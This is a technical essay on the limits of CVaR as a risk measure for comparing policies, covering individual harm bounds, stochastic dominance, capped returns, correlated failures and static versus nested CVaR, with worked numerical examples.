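An ordinary improvement in CVaR guarantees that the α-fraction of people who fare worst under the baseline gain, on average, at least as much as CVaR improves. Their average outcome is CVaR_α(Y) under the baseline and at least CVaR_α(X) under the new policy, because CVaR_α(X) is the lowest average that any α-fraction of people can have under that policy. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) bounds the same kind of effect, the average change among people below a chosen baseline outcome. In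 data on microfinance, the average effect on everyone was not statistically significant, but the effect on the poor was significantly positive.

### Why D is usually unobservable

Each person normally receives only one of the two policies. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial therefore shows how outcomes are distributed under each policy, but not how the same person would fare under both. A larger trial has the same limitation.

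An example from Kallus shows how much this matters. Suppose outcomes under both policies are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the new policy's mean is 0.5 higher. If a person's two outcomes have correlation ρ, then

CVaR_0.10(D) = 0.5 − 1.75 √(2 − 2ρ)

This is 0.5 if ρ is 1, about −2.0 if ρ is 0, and −3.0 if ρ is −1. The trial data look the same in all three cases, and the difference between the two policies' CVaRs is always 0.5.

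### Bounds for pass-or-fail outcomes

Although the trial can't reveal D, it does limit what D can be. Suppose each person either succeeds or fails, with success rate p₀ under the baseline and p₁ under the new policy. The switch harms those who would succeed under the baseline but fail under the new policy. Their share h of the population satisfies

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The upper limit holds because everyone harmed succeeds under the baseline and fails under the new policy. The lower limit holds because any fall in the success rate must come from people who are harmed. If half of a website's users would click under each of two designs, h can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

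Information about people narrows the range. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calculates the two limits within each group of people with the same recorded characteristics and averages them over the groups. He proves that no method can get tighter limits from the same data without further assumptions. The proof requires that, within each group, which policy a person gets is unrelated to how they would fare under either, and that anyone could get either policy. It also requires that one person's policy not affect another person's outcome.

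The table applies the calculation to two groups of equal size.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Lowest possible h | Highest possible h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two groups | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Everyone, ignoring the groups | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

If we ignore the groups, the switch might harm nobody, but accounting for them shows that it must harm at least 10% of people. The worst-affected 5% therefore all go from success to failure, so the CVaR of D at α = 0.05 is −1. Both policies have a CVaR of 0 at that level, so comparing their CVaRs does not reveal this harm.

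One remedy is to give the new policy only to group 2. The switch then harms at most 5% of people, and the overall success rate rises to 0.7 instead of 0.6. But for operational or ethical reasons, organisations often can't tailor a policy to every recorded characteristic.

The upper limit is often too pessimistic. In the website example, h reaches 0.5 only if everyone who clicks on one design ignores the other. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) narrows the range by assuming limits on the correlation between a person's two outcomes. If the correlation is not negative, h is at most 0.25 in this example. This assumption is often plausible, since keen users tend to click whichever design they see, but the trial can't confirm it.

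### Bounds on the CVaR of D

For outcomes of any kind, Kallus bounds the CVaR of D itself. Let Z stand for a person's recorded characteristics and τ(Z) for the average of D among people who share them. Then

CVaR_α(D) ≤ CVaR_α(τ(Z))

because averaging within groups first never lowers a CVaR. A trial can estimate the right-hand side. If it is negative, some α-fraction of people lose on average. If it is positive, individual losses may still be hidden inside the groups. In the example with two groups it is −0.2 at α = 0.05, although the true value is −1.

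The group averages alone give no lower bound, so any reassurance requires an assumption about how much people within a group differ. If nobody's change is more than b below the average for their group, then

CVaR_α(D) ≥ CVaR_α(τ(Z)) − b

Kallus also derives a bound from the variance of D within each group. The trial gives the variance of each policy's outcomes, so the evaluator has to supply only the correlation between the two policies' outcomes. Setting it to −1 gives a bound that is valid whatever the true correlation. In a simpler version, the gap between CVaR_α(τ(Z)) and CVaR_α(D) is at most the average standard deviation of D within groups, divided by 2α. At α = 0.05 that is ten times the average standard deviation, which is usually too large to be reassuring.

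Kallus tests these bounds on a large French experiment with job-search counselling. He considers replacing a privately run programme with a public one, and counts a person as a success if they find work within six months. The switch raises the success rate by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But using all the recorded characteristics, he finds with 90% confidence that the switch lowers the success rate in a group containing 56% of job seekers.

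This does not mean that 56% of people are each worse off. Kallus notes that a switch with a non-negative average effect on a pass-or-fail outcome can harm at most half of the population. The limit here is about 25%. He describes the gain of 1.22 points as a 4.9% increase, which implies that about 25% of people found work under the private programme, and only they can have lost a job because of the switch.

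The difference between the two programmes' CVaRs is useless here because about three-quarters of people fail under either programme, so both CVaRs are 0 at every tail level up to about 0.74. The bound on D is more informative, but it depends on which characteristics the researchers recorded. With only four (age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region), it detects no significant risk.

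In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus applies the pass-or-fail limits to the same experiment. Without personal characteristics, the lowest possible share of people harmed by the switch is 0. Including those characteristics raises it above 0, even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must harm somebody. The data can't identify which individuals are harmed, so an investigator can only start with the groups whose average effect is negative.

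Lambros and Melo (2025), in *Welfare at Risk*, fix a size of loss, such as one that would entitle people to compensation, and ask how large a group could have an average loss of that size. This reverses the usual CVaR bound, which fixes the group's size and limits its average loss. Because the loss is still an average, the group can be larger than the number of people who each lose that much. They also warn that bounds from one population can be systematically too optimistic for another, and widen the bounds to allow for a stated amount of difference between the two.

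### When both outcomes are available

In a simulator, an evaluator can run both policies from the same starting situation with the same random numbers, so that a delivery robot meets the same traffic and weather under each, and then calculate D for each pair of runs. Each chance event needs its own random number, because otherwise the two runs stop matching as soon as one policy triggers an extra event.

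The resulting D also depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. Suppose each policy fails on 10% of runs. If both fail on the lowest tenth of the random numbers, D is always 0. If one fails on the lowest tenth and the other on the highest, the new policy does worse on 10% of runs. Each policy has the same return distribution in both programs, so we can't tell from real runs of each policy which program is right.

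*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) extends the idea to recorded runs. The method infers which chance events could have produced the record, then replays them under the new policy. The replay is reliable only if the method has an accurate structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each event from its causes and random noise.

An evaluator can also pair results by giving the same prompt to an old and a new language model, but comparing one answer from each is misleading. If both models answer a prompt correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other, the new one will do worse on 9% of comparisons although neither is better. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. With 20 answers from each model, the CVaR of D for two equally good models would still be about −0.20 over many such prompts at α = 0.05.

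### Must a safe change harm nobody?

Some economists think a decision-maker needs only the distribution of outcomes under each policy. Kallus cites Imbens and Wooldridge, who argue that the choice should depend on the policymaker's preferences over these distributions. He objects that this treats the choice as a lottery in which the policymaker draws one person's outcome, and he says that someone concerned with fairness should "worry about the individuals, not the policymaker".

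In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) take a similar view and build individual harm into the objective of the decision-making algorithm. In a model of drug doses fitted to trial data, they find that choosing doses by their average effects leads to unnecessarily harmful doses, while their method finds doses that are equally effective and significantly less harmful. When two options are equally effective, there is little reason not to choose the one that harms fewer people.

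Cases are harder when avoiding individual harm requires a trade-off. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a hypothetical choice between three treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They score the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). The last column, added here, gives the CVaR of each treatment.

| Treatment | Outcomes and their scores | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
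|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 | 2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 | 3 |

Weak antibiotics have the best CVaR because nobody dies or develops extensive resistance, but they leave between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients worse off than they would be without treatment. A rule against harming most patients would exclude weak antibiotics but allow a death rate of one in six.

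Sawant and Stensrud show that such a rule can also contradict itself. Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose. At least half of patients gain from replacing no treatment with strong antibiotics, and at least half gain from replacing strong antibiotics with weak ones. The doctor makes both switches and ends up with weak antibiotics, which the rule would have rejected in a direct comparison with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always rank treatments consistently. CVaR at a fixed tail level does too, because it gives each treatment a single score.

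The contradiction arises because the doctor changes the standard of comparison after the first switch. A doctor who compared both kinds of antibiotic with no treatment would accept the strong ones and reject the weak ones. But a fixed standard gives special protection to whatever people had first, even if they had it only by accident.

Counting the people harmed also ignores how much each person loses. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) develops a method that caps the probability of harming a new person. It notes that treating a small random share of people would trivially meet the cap. A cap on harm is therefore useful only alongside a measure of benefit.

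A less demanding rule would protect identifiable groups instead of individuals, by requiring that no group loses on average. A trial can test this for groups that are large enough, and the rule would reject both swaps at the start of this section. But it would also preserve unfair advantages. If a new policy lowered group A's outcomes from 10 to 9 and raised group B's from 2 to 8, the CVaR at α = 0.05 would rise from 2 to 8, but the rule would reject the policy because group A loses 1. Allowing each group a small average loss, fixed before the trial, would permit this change and still reject the swaps.

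## Which dangers can a good CVaR conceal?

Switching policies can harm individuals without lowering CVaR. CVaR can also hide other dangers, even when the evaluator knows the return distribution exactly, because it reduces the whole tail to one average. Still others arise earlier, when someone chooses what the return measures and under which conditions to test the policy.

### Two policies with the same CVaR

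Policy A loses 10 in 2% of its runs, and policy B loses 100 in 0.2%. Both otherwise lose nothing.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| CVaR at α = 5% | −4 | −4 |
| CVaR at α = 1% | −10 | −20 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2% | −10 | −100 |
| Chance of a loss | 2% | 0.2% |

At α = 5%, the tail of policy A consists of the 2% of runs that return −10 and another 3% that are harmless, so its CVaR is (0.02 × −10)/0.05 = −4. Policy B returns −100 in 0.2% of runs, so its CVaR is also (0.002 × −100)/0.05 = −4. If −10 stands for a repair bill and −100 for a destroyed warehouse, an owner would want to know which policy they were getting, but they can't tell from the CVaR at 5%.

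The general reason takes two lines of algebra. Let M be the highest possible return, and let the policy fall short of M with probability at most α. Every quantile above level α then equals M. The mean is the average of all the quantiles, so

mean = α × CVaR_α + (1 − α) × M

and therefore

CVaR_α = M − (M − mean)/α

With M and α fixed, CVaR ranks such policies exactly as the mean does, because a higher mean always gives a higher CVaR. Policy C, which loses 1,000 in 0.01% of its runs, has a mean of −0.1 and a CVaR of −2 at α = 5%, so CVaR ranks it above A and B even though its worst loss is the largest of the three.

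Bourigault and colleagues state this result as a proposition, under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". They assume a fixed policy with a limited number of steps, and a grid that contains every return the policy can accumulate along the way. The formula holds for any distribution with a maximum, but they needed the grid to show that, in this case, the best way to allocate test runs for estimating CVaR is also the best way to allocate them for estimating the mean. The situation also arose in practice when they tested language models on financial questions, where choosing samples to suit the mean worked at least as well as choosing them to suit the tail.

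Before deployment, a developer hopes that any failures will be rarer than α. If a policy fails less than 5% of the time and otherwise earns the maximum return, its 5% CVaR can be calculated from its mean and that maximum, so reporting the CVaR alongside the mean adds no information.

### A curve over tail levels

No single tail level shows both how often losses occur and how large they are. A smaller α separates A from B but creates other ties. At α = 0.2%, B has the same CVaR as a policy that loses 100 in 2% of its runs, ten times as often as B does.

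Evaluators can instead report CVaR as a curve over α. For policy A, CVaR is −10 up to α = 2% and −0.2/α above that. For policy B, it is −100 up to α = 0.2% and −0.2/α above that. The two curves coincide from α = 2% upwards, and A's is higher at every smaller α.

Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, base a rule on the curve of CVaR against α because CVaR "does not distinguish across different tail behaviors with the same mean". In their example, written here as returns, one normal distribution has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.125, and another has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about −1.33 at α = 1%. At α = 0.25%, the second has a worse CVaR, about −1.55 compared with −1.39, because it is more spread out.

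The rule sets a minimum CVaR at each of several tail levels, and a policy must meet all of them. The score is the smallest amount by which the policy clears its minimums, or the largest shortfall if it misses any. With minimums of 0 at α = 1% and −0.1 at α = 0.25%, the two distributions score −1.33 and −1.45, so the one with the longer tail scores lower. When Burzoni and colleagues applied a similar rule to two US share indices from 1999 to 2020, it gave roughly the same risk as ordinary CVaR most of the time, but visibly higher risk in the crises of 2000, 2008 and 2020.

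The result can depend heavily on the choice of minimums. In *Risk measures based on target risk profiles*, Alexander, Laudagé and Sass (2024) tested a wider family of such rules on US share prices. Small changes in the data sharply changed the results of rules with stepped minimums. When the researchers recalculated the minimums from recent prices, the rules could understate a crisis because the crisis had also loosened the minimums. An operator who compares each new policy with the recent record of the policy in use runs the same risk.

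### Second-order stochastic dominance

An evaluator can also use the baseline's own curve as the minimum, and accept a new policy only if its CVaR is at least as high at every tail level. This condition is equivalent to second-order stochastic dominance. A return X dominates a return Y in this sense if

E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every increasing concave function u

A concave u describes a risk-averse person, for whom each further unit lost matters at least as much as the one before. Dominance therefore means that every such person who judges by expected utility would accept the switch.

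The link to CVaR runs through the average shortfall below a cutoff b, which is E[(b − X)⁺]. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, smaller shortfalls at every cutoff give a CVaR at least as high at every α. The converse follows from a companion formula:

E[(b − X)⁺] = max over α of { α(b − CVaR_α(X)) }

A higher CVaR at every α therefore means a smaller shortfall at every cutoff. Any risk-averse utility can be approximated by a multiple of the return minus penalties for falling below various cutoffs. A policy with a higher CVaR at every α thus has at least as high an expected value of every such utility.

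Policies A and B have the same mean and the same 5% CVaR, but A dominates B, so no risk-averse owner should prefer B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C's CVaR is higher than A's for α above 1% and lower for α below 1%. A rule that required dominance would therefore block replacing either of these two policies with the other.

That strictness is the method's main weakness. A useful policy whose worst run is slightly worse than the baseline's can never dominate the baseline, no matter how rare that run is or how much the policy gains elsewhere. A finite test also cannot show that the policy's curve stays above the baseline's as α approaches zero, because small samples miss rare failures.

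Statisticians therefore use relaxed versions of second-order dominance. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses tests of two such versions, "almost" and "relative" second-order dominance, to compare language models on measures such as toxicity. The paper prefers these to first-order tests, which compare the quantiles one by one, because it holds that first-order tests do not assess the lower tail. But strict first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so this objection applies mainly to relaxed first-order tests, which may tolerate a violation in the tail. A relaxed second-order test can also tolerate a small violation there, so the evaluator should check where any violation falls.

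### A separate limit on severe failures

A limit on the failure rate is simpler to explain than a curve, but the result for A and B depends on what counts as a failure. If any loss counts, B looks ten times safer. If only losses above 50 count and the limit is one run in a thousand, A passes and B fails. Policy C also passes, because it loses 1,000 only once in 10,000 runs, so the limit has to be combined with a tail measure or a cap on the largest loss.

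Banking rules already pair the two kinds of measure. *Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes a framework in which banks calculate CVaR over the worst 2.5% of market outcomes and calculate a default risk charge separately. The charge is a one-year VaR at the 99.9% level, intended for the risk that borrowers in the trading book fail to pay. According to the paper, defaults make any risk measure unstable because the extreme values are so pronounced.

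Insurers can combine the measures in a similar way. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, the law limits an insurer's chance of insolvency to 0.5%, and the insurer sets its own buffer based on the worst 2.5% of outcomes. It then holds whichever amount of capital is larger.

Training a policy to meet a failure limit is harder than checking whether it does. Tangri and Calliess point out in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) that a signal that is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise is almost always 0, so a learner has to experience failures before it can learn to avoid them.

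### Good results above the quantile

Nothing above the α-quantile affects CVaR. *Return Capping* (2025) uses this fact to train policies, reducing every return above a cap to the cap. It shows that training on the capped returns is equivalent to maximising CVaR if the cap is set appropriately. A policy can therefore lose its best results without changing its CVaR, and a policy that does nothing useful can score highest.

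*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes a betting game in which the policy with the best CVaR at α = 2% never bets, even though the bets are very favorable. A player starts with 5 units of money and may bet up to 5 on each of ten games. Each bet wins the stake with probability 0.7, wins ten times the stake with probability 0.05, and otherwise loses it, for an average profit of 0.95 per unit staked. A player who staked 1 on every game would finish with an average of about 3 in the worst 2% of runs, whereas a player who never bets always keeps the original 5.

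In their second test, a shop orders stock for ten periods without knowing the demand. The table converts their costs into money and profit and compares three planners at α = 2%.

| What the planner optimises | Betting: CVaR | Betting: mean | Shop: CVaR | Shop: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 113.8 |
| CVaR first, then the mean | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 149.6 |
| Mean only | 0 | 41.7 | −16.4 | 164.4 |

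The first two planners have practically the same CVaR in the shop, but the second earns about 36 more on average. The first keeps preparing for the worst case even in runs that have already gone too well to end in the tail. In such runs, the second rules out any action that could still lead to a result below the VaR under the worst possible luck, then chooses the remaining action with the best average.

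Reporting the mean beside the CVaR would show the difference between the two shops. But using the mean only to break ties doesn't help in the betting game, where the second planner never bets either. To get a policy that bets, the operator has to accept a lower CVaR, either by setting a minimum CVaR and maximising the mean among the policies that meet it, or by choosing a larger α. Rigter and colleagues note that a suitable minimum can be hard to choose. At α = 20%, their second planner bets and finishes with 24.4 on average.

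Ignoring good results can also stop a policy from learning. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's simulated maze, a policy earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points, with no upper limit. A longer route avoids the zone and has the best CVaR.

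The standard training method collects a batch of runs and learns only from the worst 5%. Early on, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard and had the same low return, so the worst 5% all had the same return. No small change to the policy could improve their average, and the method never used the few runs that had found the long route. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst 25% of runs have equal returns, trained on batches of 400, has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping this plateau within a million training steps.

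Their remedy starts by training on all the runs and gradually narrows to the worst 5%. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second learning signal that uses the good runs. Both methods help a learner find the policy with the best CVaR but don't change which policy that is, so a perfect learner would still refuse to bet in the betting game.

### Harms that the return leaves out

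CVaR describes the tail of the return, so it misses any harm the return leaves out. In the shop, the return is profit, which is the revenue from sales minus the cost of buying and storing stock. When a customer finds the shelf empty, the shop loses a sale, but the return includes no penalty for the customer's wasted trip. If the shop opened with no stock and never ordered any, its profit would be 0 in every run, and so would its CVaR. That is well above the −16.4 of the policy with the highest average profit, even though the shop would turn away demand for about 100 units per run.

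A missing harm can be added to the return, but only if somebody has thought of it and can measure it. For example, a penalty of 1 for each unit of unmet demand would lower the empty shop's mean from 0 to about −100. A separate record of complaints or injuries can reveal other harms, but usually only after the policy is in use. When an automated judge scores a language model's answers, any harms it fails to detect are also left out of the return.

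A return can also understate a harm by capping the recorded loss. If an evaluator scores every loss above 10 as a loss of 10, policy A's CVaR at α = 5% stays at −4, but policy B's rises from −4 to −0.4, so B looks better than A even though it is the worse policy.

Such limits are common in published tests. Bourigault and colleagues score answers to financial questions between 0 and 1, with lower scores for larger numerical errors and 0 for invalid answers. Once an answer scores 0, a larger error can't lower its score, even if acting on it would cost far more. In the maze of Greenberg and colleagues, the step penalty stops at 32, so a policy that wanders and never arrives scores −32. On the short route, the worst 5% of runs are those with the largest quarter of payments to the guard. These payments average about 76, so the route's CVaR is at most about −60. CVaR therefore ranks wandering above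 taking the short route.

Capping losses is useful because computing a lower bound on CVaR requires a known minimum return. An evaluator can keep the capped score for this bound and also publish the uncapped losses and the share of runs that reached the minimum. For language-model answers, however, there may be no uncapped losses to publish until someone estimates how much a wrong answer harms its user.

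### Conditions missing from the test

The tail of the test results depends on the test conditions as much as on the policy. If policy B loses 100 when it snows and nothing otherwise, and it snowed in 0.2% of test runs, its 5% CVaR is −4. In a winter when it snows in 10% of runs, the same policy has a mean of −10 and a CVaR of −100. In its dual form, the 5% CVaR is the worst mean possible if no outcome becomes more than 20 times as likely as in the test, so it doesn't cover this fiftyfold increase in snow.

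Tests built on real data can still lack rare, severe conditions. Rigter and colleagues planned car journeys across Los Angeles using records from 263 traffic sensors. To represent rare but severe jams, they added a random amount between 0 and 0.1 to the probability of the slowest freeway times. The routes with the best average took 120 minutes on average and 316 in the worst 2% of runs, while routes planned for CVaR took 164 and 211 minutes. The apparent danger of the faster routes therefore depends partly on a probability that the researchers chose rather than measured.

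Their adjustment is a simple stress test, in which the tester makes bad conditions more frequent. The sampling method of Greenberg and colleagues does this automatically during training. It learns which conditions produce low returns, such as certain hours of the day for a self-driving car, and draws more runs from them. It gives each run an importance weight so that the estimate still reflects the ordinary frequencies. They prove that drawing runs only from the tail would reduce the variance of the learning signal by a factor of at least 1/α, or 20 at α = 5%.

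A tester can use the same runs without the weights as a stress test of how the policy performs in snow. The result stays valid if snow becomes more common, whereas the CVaR does not. But a stress test covers only conditions that somebody has listed and can reproduce. It also doesn't measure how likely those conditions are, so a bad result doesn't by itself show whether the policy is too dangerous to use.

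### Copies that fail together

Only the CVaR of the total return shows whether copies of a policy fail together. At α = 5%, each of 1,000 copies of policy A has a CVaR of −4, whether the copies fail independently or a shared flaw makes them all fail in the same 2% of rounds. The CVaR of their total return is about −290 if failures are independent and −4,000 if the copies share the flaw.

The operator can divide the CVaR of the total among the copies by averaging each copy's return over the worst 5% of rounds for the whole fleet. These shares always add up to the CVaR of the total. Each copy's share is about −0.29 in the independent case and −4 in the other. Researchers use the same calculation, called "marginal expected shortfall", to estimate how much each bank contributes to the risk of the financial system.

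The calculation requires records of how the copies perform at the same time, which testing one copy after another doesn't supply. Even a fleet's own records may contain no joint failure if the cause would be new, such as a faulty update sent to every copy at once. The operator can then compute only the total loss if all copies failed, and decide whether to stagger updates or run different policies side by side.

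### People and programs that seek out the tail

All these calculations assume that bad situations come up by chance. If one request in 500 makes policy B lose 100, an attacker who finds such a request can send it every time. The mean and the CVaR are then both −100, however rare the request is in ordinary use. Testers can search for such requests before an attacker does, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

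The danger can also come from the incentives of whoever chooses the policy. Take a trading program that gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 4 with probability 0.01. Its CVaR at α = 5% is (0.01 × −4 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 0. By the scaling axiom, a program that trades a thousand times as much also has a CVaR of 0. A rule that CVaR must not be negative permits this larger program, even though it loses 4,000 with probability 0.01. A trader who shares in the gains but whose worst penalty is being fired has an incentive to trade on the larger scale.

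*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the problem to this scaling property. It reports a theorem of Armstrong and Brigo about traders who become less sensitive to further losses as their losses grow. In a market where every possible payoff can be bought, such a trader can meet a limit on CVaR and still get as close as they like to their maximum possible satisfaction. The theorem describes an idealised market, and the paper finds that the necessary positions are unlikely in a simpler standard model when α is small. In *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, Koch-Medina and Munari (2016) reach a related conclusion about capital rules for financial firms, that CVaR may leave room for regulatory arbitrage. They advise caution in using the measure but don't rule it out.

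*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* suggests that a risk manager might do better to set a limit based on expected utility, with an ordinary risk-averse utility function. If that function falls ever more steeply as losses grow, the trading program will break the limit if it is scaled up enough. The manager then has to judge how much worse a loss of 4,000 is than a thousand losses of 4, which CVaR does not require.

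## Does a good CVaR at the start of a run mean caution all the way through?

A policy can have a good CVaR and still take large risks partway through a run. Episode-level CVaR is usually static, meaning the evaluator computes it once, on the total return as seen from the start. Anything that raises the average return of the worst runs improves it, and a gamble may do that when a run is already going badly.

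### A gamble in the bad state

Suppose a coin toss leads either to a good state worth 10 or to a bad state. In the bad state, a cautious policy always gets −1, while a gambling policy gets −4 or +4 with equal probability. The table compares the two policies at α = 50%.

| | Cautious policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR judged from the start | −1 | 0 |
| CVaR judged on arrival in the bad state | −1 | −4 |

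At the start of a run, the worst half of possible runs are those that reach the bad state. CVaR averages over all of them, so the gamble contributes its mean of 0. Once a run has reached the bad state, the worst half of the remaining possibilities contains only the gambles that lose.

This reversal is called time inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines when a measure is time consistent. Restated for returns, the definition requires that if two policies earn the same reward now, and one scores at least as high as the other in every situation that may come next, it must also score at least as high now. Static CVaR violates this because it ranks the cautious policy lower at the start, even though that policy scores the same in the good state and higher in the bad one.

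The ranking of two policies can therefore depend on where in the run testing begins. A tester who starts every run with the coin toss would choose the gambling policy, while one who starts in the bad state would choose the cautious one. An operator who follows the first tester gets a policy that gambles once it reaches the bad state.

The same thing happens at small tail levels if the bad state is rare. Suppose it occurs on 4% of runs and the other runs return 10. At α = 5%, the cautious policy has a CVaR of (0.04 × −1 + 0.01 × 10)/0.05 = 1.2, and the gambling policy has a CVaR of 2. All the runs that reach the bad state fall inside the tail, so only their average return affects the comparison. Static CVaR therefore does not reward caution within an emergency that is rarer than α, as long as every result there is worse than the results elsewhere.

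A policy that keeps recalculating CVaR has a different problem, because it can abandon a plan that had a better CVaR. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes an agent that computes the CVaR of its remaining return at every step, always with the same α. In the coin-toss example, this agent would plan to gamble but then take the −1 on arrival. Its actual CVaR would be −1, although its plan had a CVaR of 0.

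To carry out the original plan, the agent has to raise its tail level from 50% to 100% in the bad state, which means judging by the average there. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 proof by Godin that static CVaR is time consistent, under technical conditions, if the tail level varies in the right way over time. But the right sequence of levels is hard to derive.

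### Nested CVaR

Nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic CVaR, keeps α fixed and applies the measure again at every step. Let R be the reward from the current step and X′ the next situation. The nested value of a situation x is

N(x) = CVaR_α( R + N(X′) )

with N = 0 at the end of the run. In the coin-toss example, the bad state is worth −4 to the gambling policy and −1 to the cautious one. The good state is worth 10 to both, so the worst half of the coin toss is the bad state, and the values at the start are again −4 and −1. The cautious policy ranks higher at both times.

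*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that nested CVaR is time consistent and that a policy can maximise it using only the current situation. Maximising static CVaR may also require information about how the run has gone so far. A planner can compute nested CVaR by working backwards, and Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, choose it over static CVaR because it takes less computation.

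However, nested CVaR can be far too cautious. Suppose one policy loses 5 only if three mishaps happen in a row, each with a 10% chance, and another avoids the risk by taking a certain loss of 4 at the start. At α = 10%, after two mishaps, the worst tenth of outcomes is the third mishap, so nested CVaR is −5. The worst tenth at each earlier step is also a mishap, so the value of −5 carries back to the start. Nested CVaR therefore ranks the certain loss of 4 above a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5, although the static CVaR of the risky policy is only −0.05. Gagne and Dayan give a similar example, with a certain loss of 4 and an extremely remote loss of 5.

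Nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. At α = 50%, suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 0 or to a state that returns −10 with probability 0.25 and 12 otherwise. The worst half of the second state's results averages (0.25 × −10 + 0.25 × 12)/0.5 = 1, so the nested calculation treats it as the better state and gives 0 overall. The static CVaR is −2.5, because the worst half of all runs includes the one in eight that loses 10. *Return Capping* likewise warns that nested CVaR can lead to behaviour that is too conservative or too optimistic, and gives ease of interpretation as a reason to prefer the static form.

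An evaluator can't calculate nested CVaR from only the total return of each run. *RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies with identical return distributions and the same static CVaR of 0.41, but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36.

The nested CVaR also depends on the number of steps. Suppose a policy loses 4 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. If a single step decides the outcome, the CVaR at α = 50% is −2. If two coin tosses decide it, with a loss only after two tails, the nested CVaR at the same α is −4. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) raises this objection for traders, since the nested value of a hedge depends on how often they revise it. The paper also explains that reapplying CVaR to the remaining return at a fixed α does not make it time consistent, because among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the average and the worst case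 are time consistent.

Errors in nested CVaR also compound over steps. With three steps left, one factor in Pariente and Indelman's error bound is 3 + 2/α + 1/α². This factor is 6 at α = 1, where CVaR is an ordinary average, and 443 at α = 5%.

Static CVaR is usually the better measure for an operator who bears the total result of each run, provided that someone also examines how the policy behaves once a run is going badly. Nested CVaR is better when a policy must remain acceptable to someone who judges it partway through, such as a doctor who reviews a treatment every week. But it needs few steps or a fairly large α, because otherwise it may measure little more than the worst case.

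### Why splitting static CVaR into steps fails

Researchers have tried to keep the static measure and still plan by working backwards. Let p_s be the probability that the first step leads to situation s. The static CVaR of a fixed policy is

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of Σ_s w_s × CVaR_{αw_s/p_s}(X given s)

where the new probabilities w_s sum to 1 and none exceeds p_s/α. This is the dual form of CVaR applied to one step. A hypothetical opponent chooses the new probabilities, and each situation gets its own tail level. In the coin-toss example, the opponent moves all the probability to the bad state, where the tail level becomes 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1.

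The formula also gives a test for whether the ranking can depend on when CVaR is measured. Suppose two policies take the same first action. If one has at least as high a CVaR as the other at every tail level in every situation that may follow, its CVaR at the start is also at least as high. The gamble fails this test because its CVaR is higher than that of the certain −1 only at tail levels above 80%.

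In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned the formula into a planning method that chooses the best action separately for each situation and tail level. Many later papers adopted this method, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can give the wrong answer however finely the planner divides the tail levels.

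In their counterexample, α is 50% and a run starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, the policy chooses between a sure return of 0 and a risky action that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always returns 10. The table gives the expected return when the opponent moves different amounts of probability to the first state and then makes the worst results there as likely as the rules allow.

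| New probability of the first state | Sure action | Risky action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A real policy must choose an action before the opponent moves, so its CVaR is the lowest number in its column, which is 0 for the sure action and −14 for the risky one. The planning method picks the better action in each row and then takes the lowest result, which is 4, a value no policy achieves. The two actions tie in that row, so the method may select the risky one and give a CVaR of 4 when the true value is −14.

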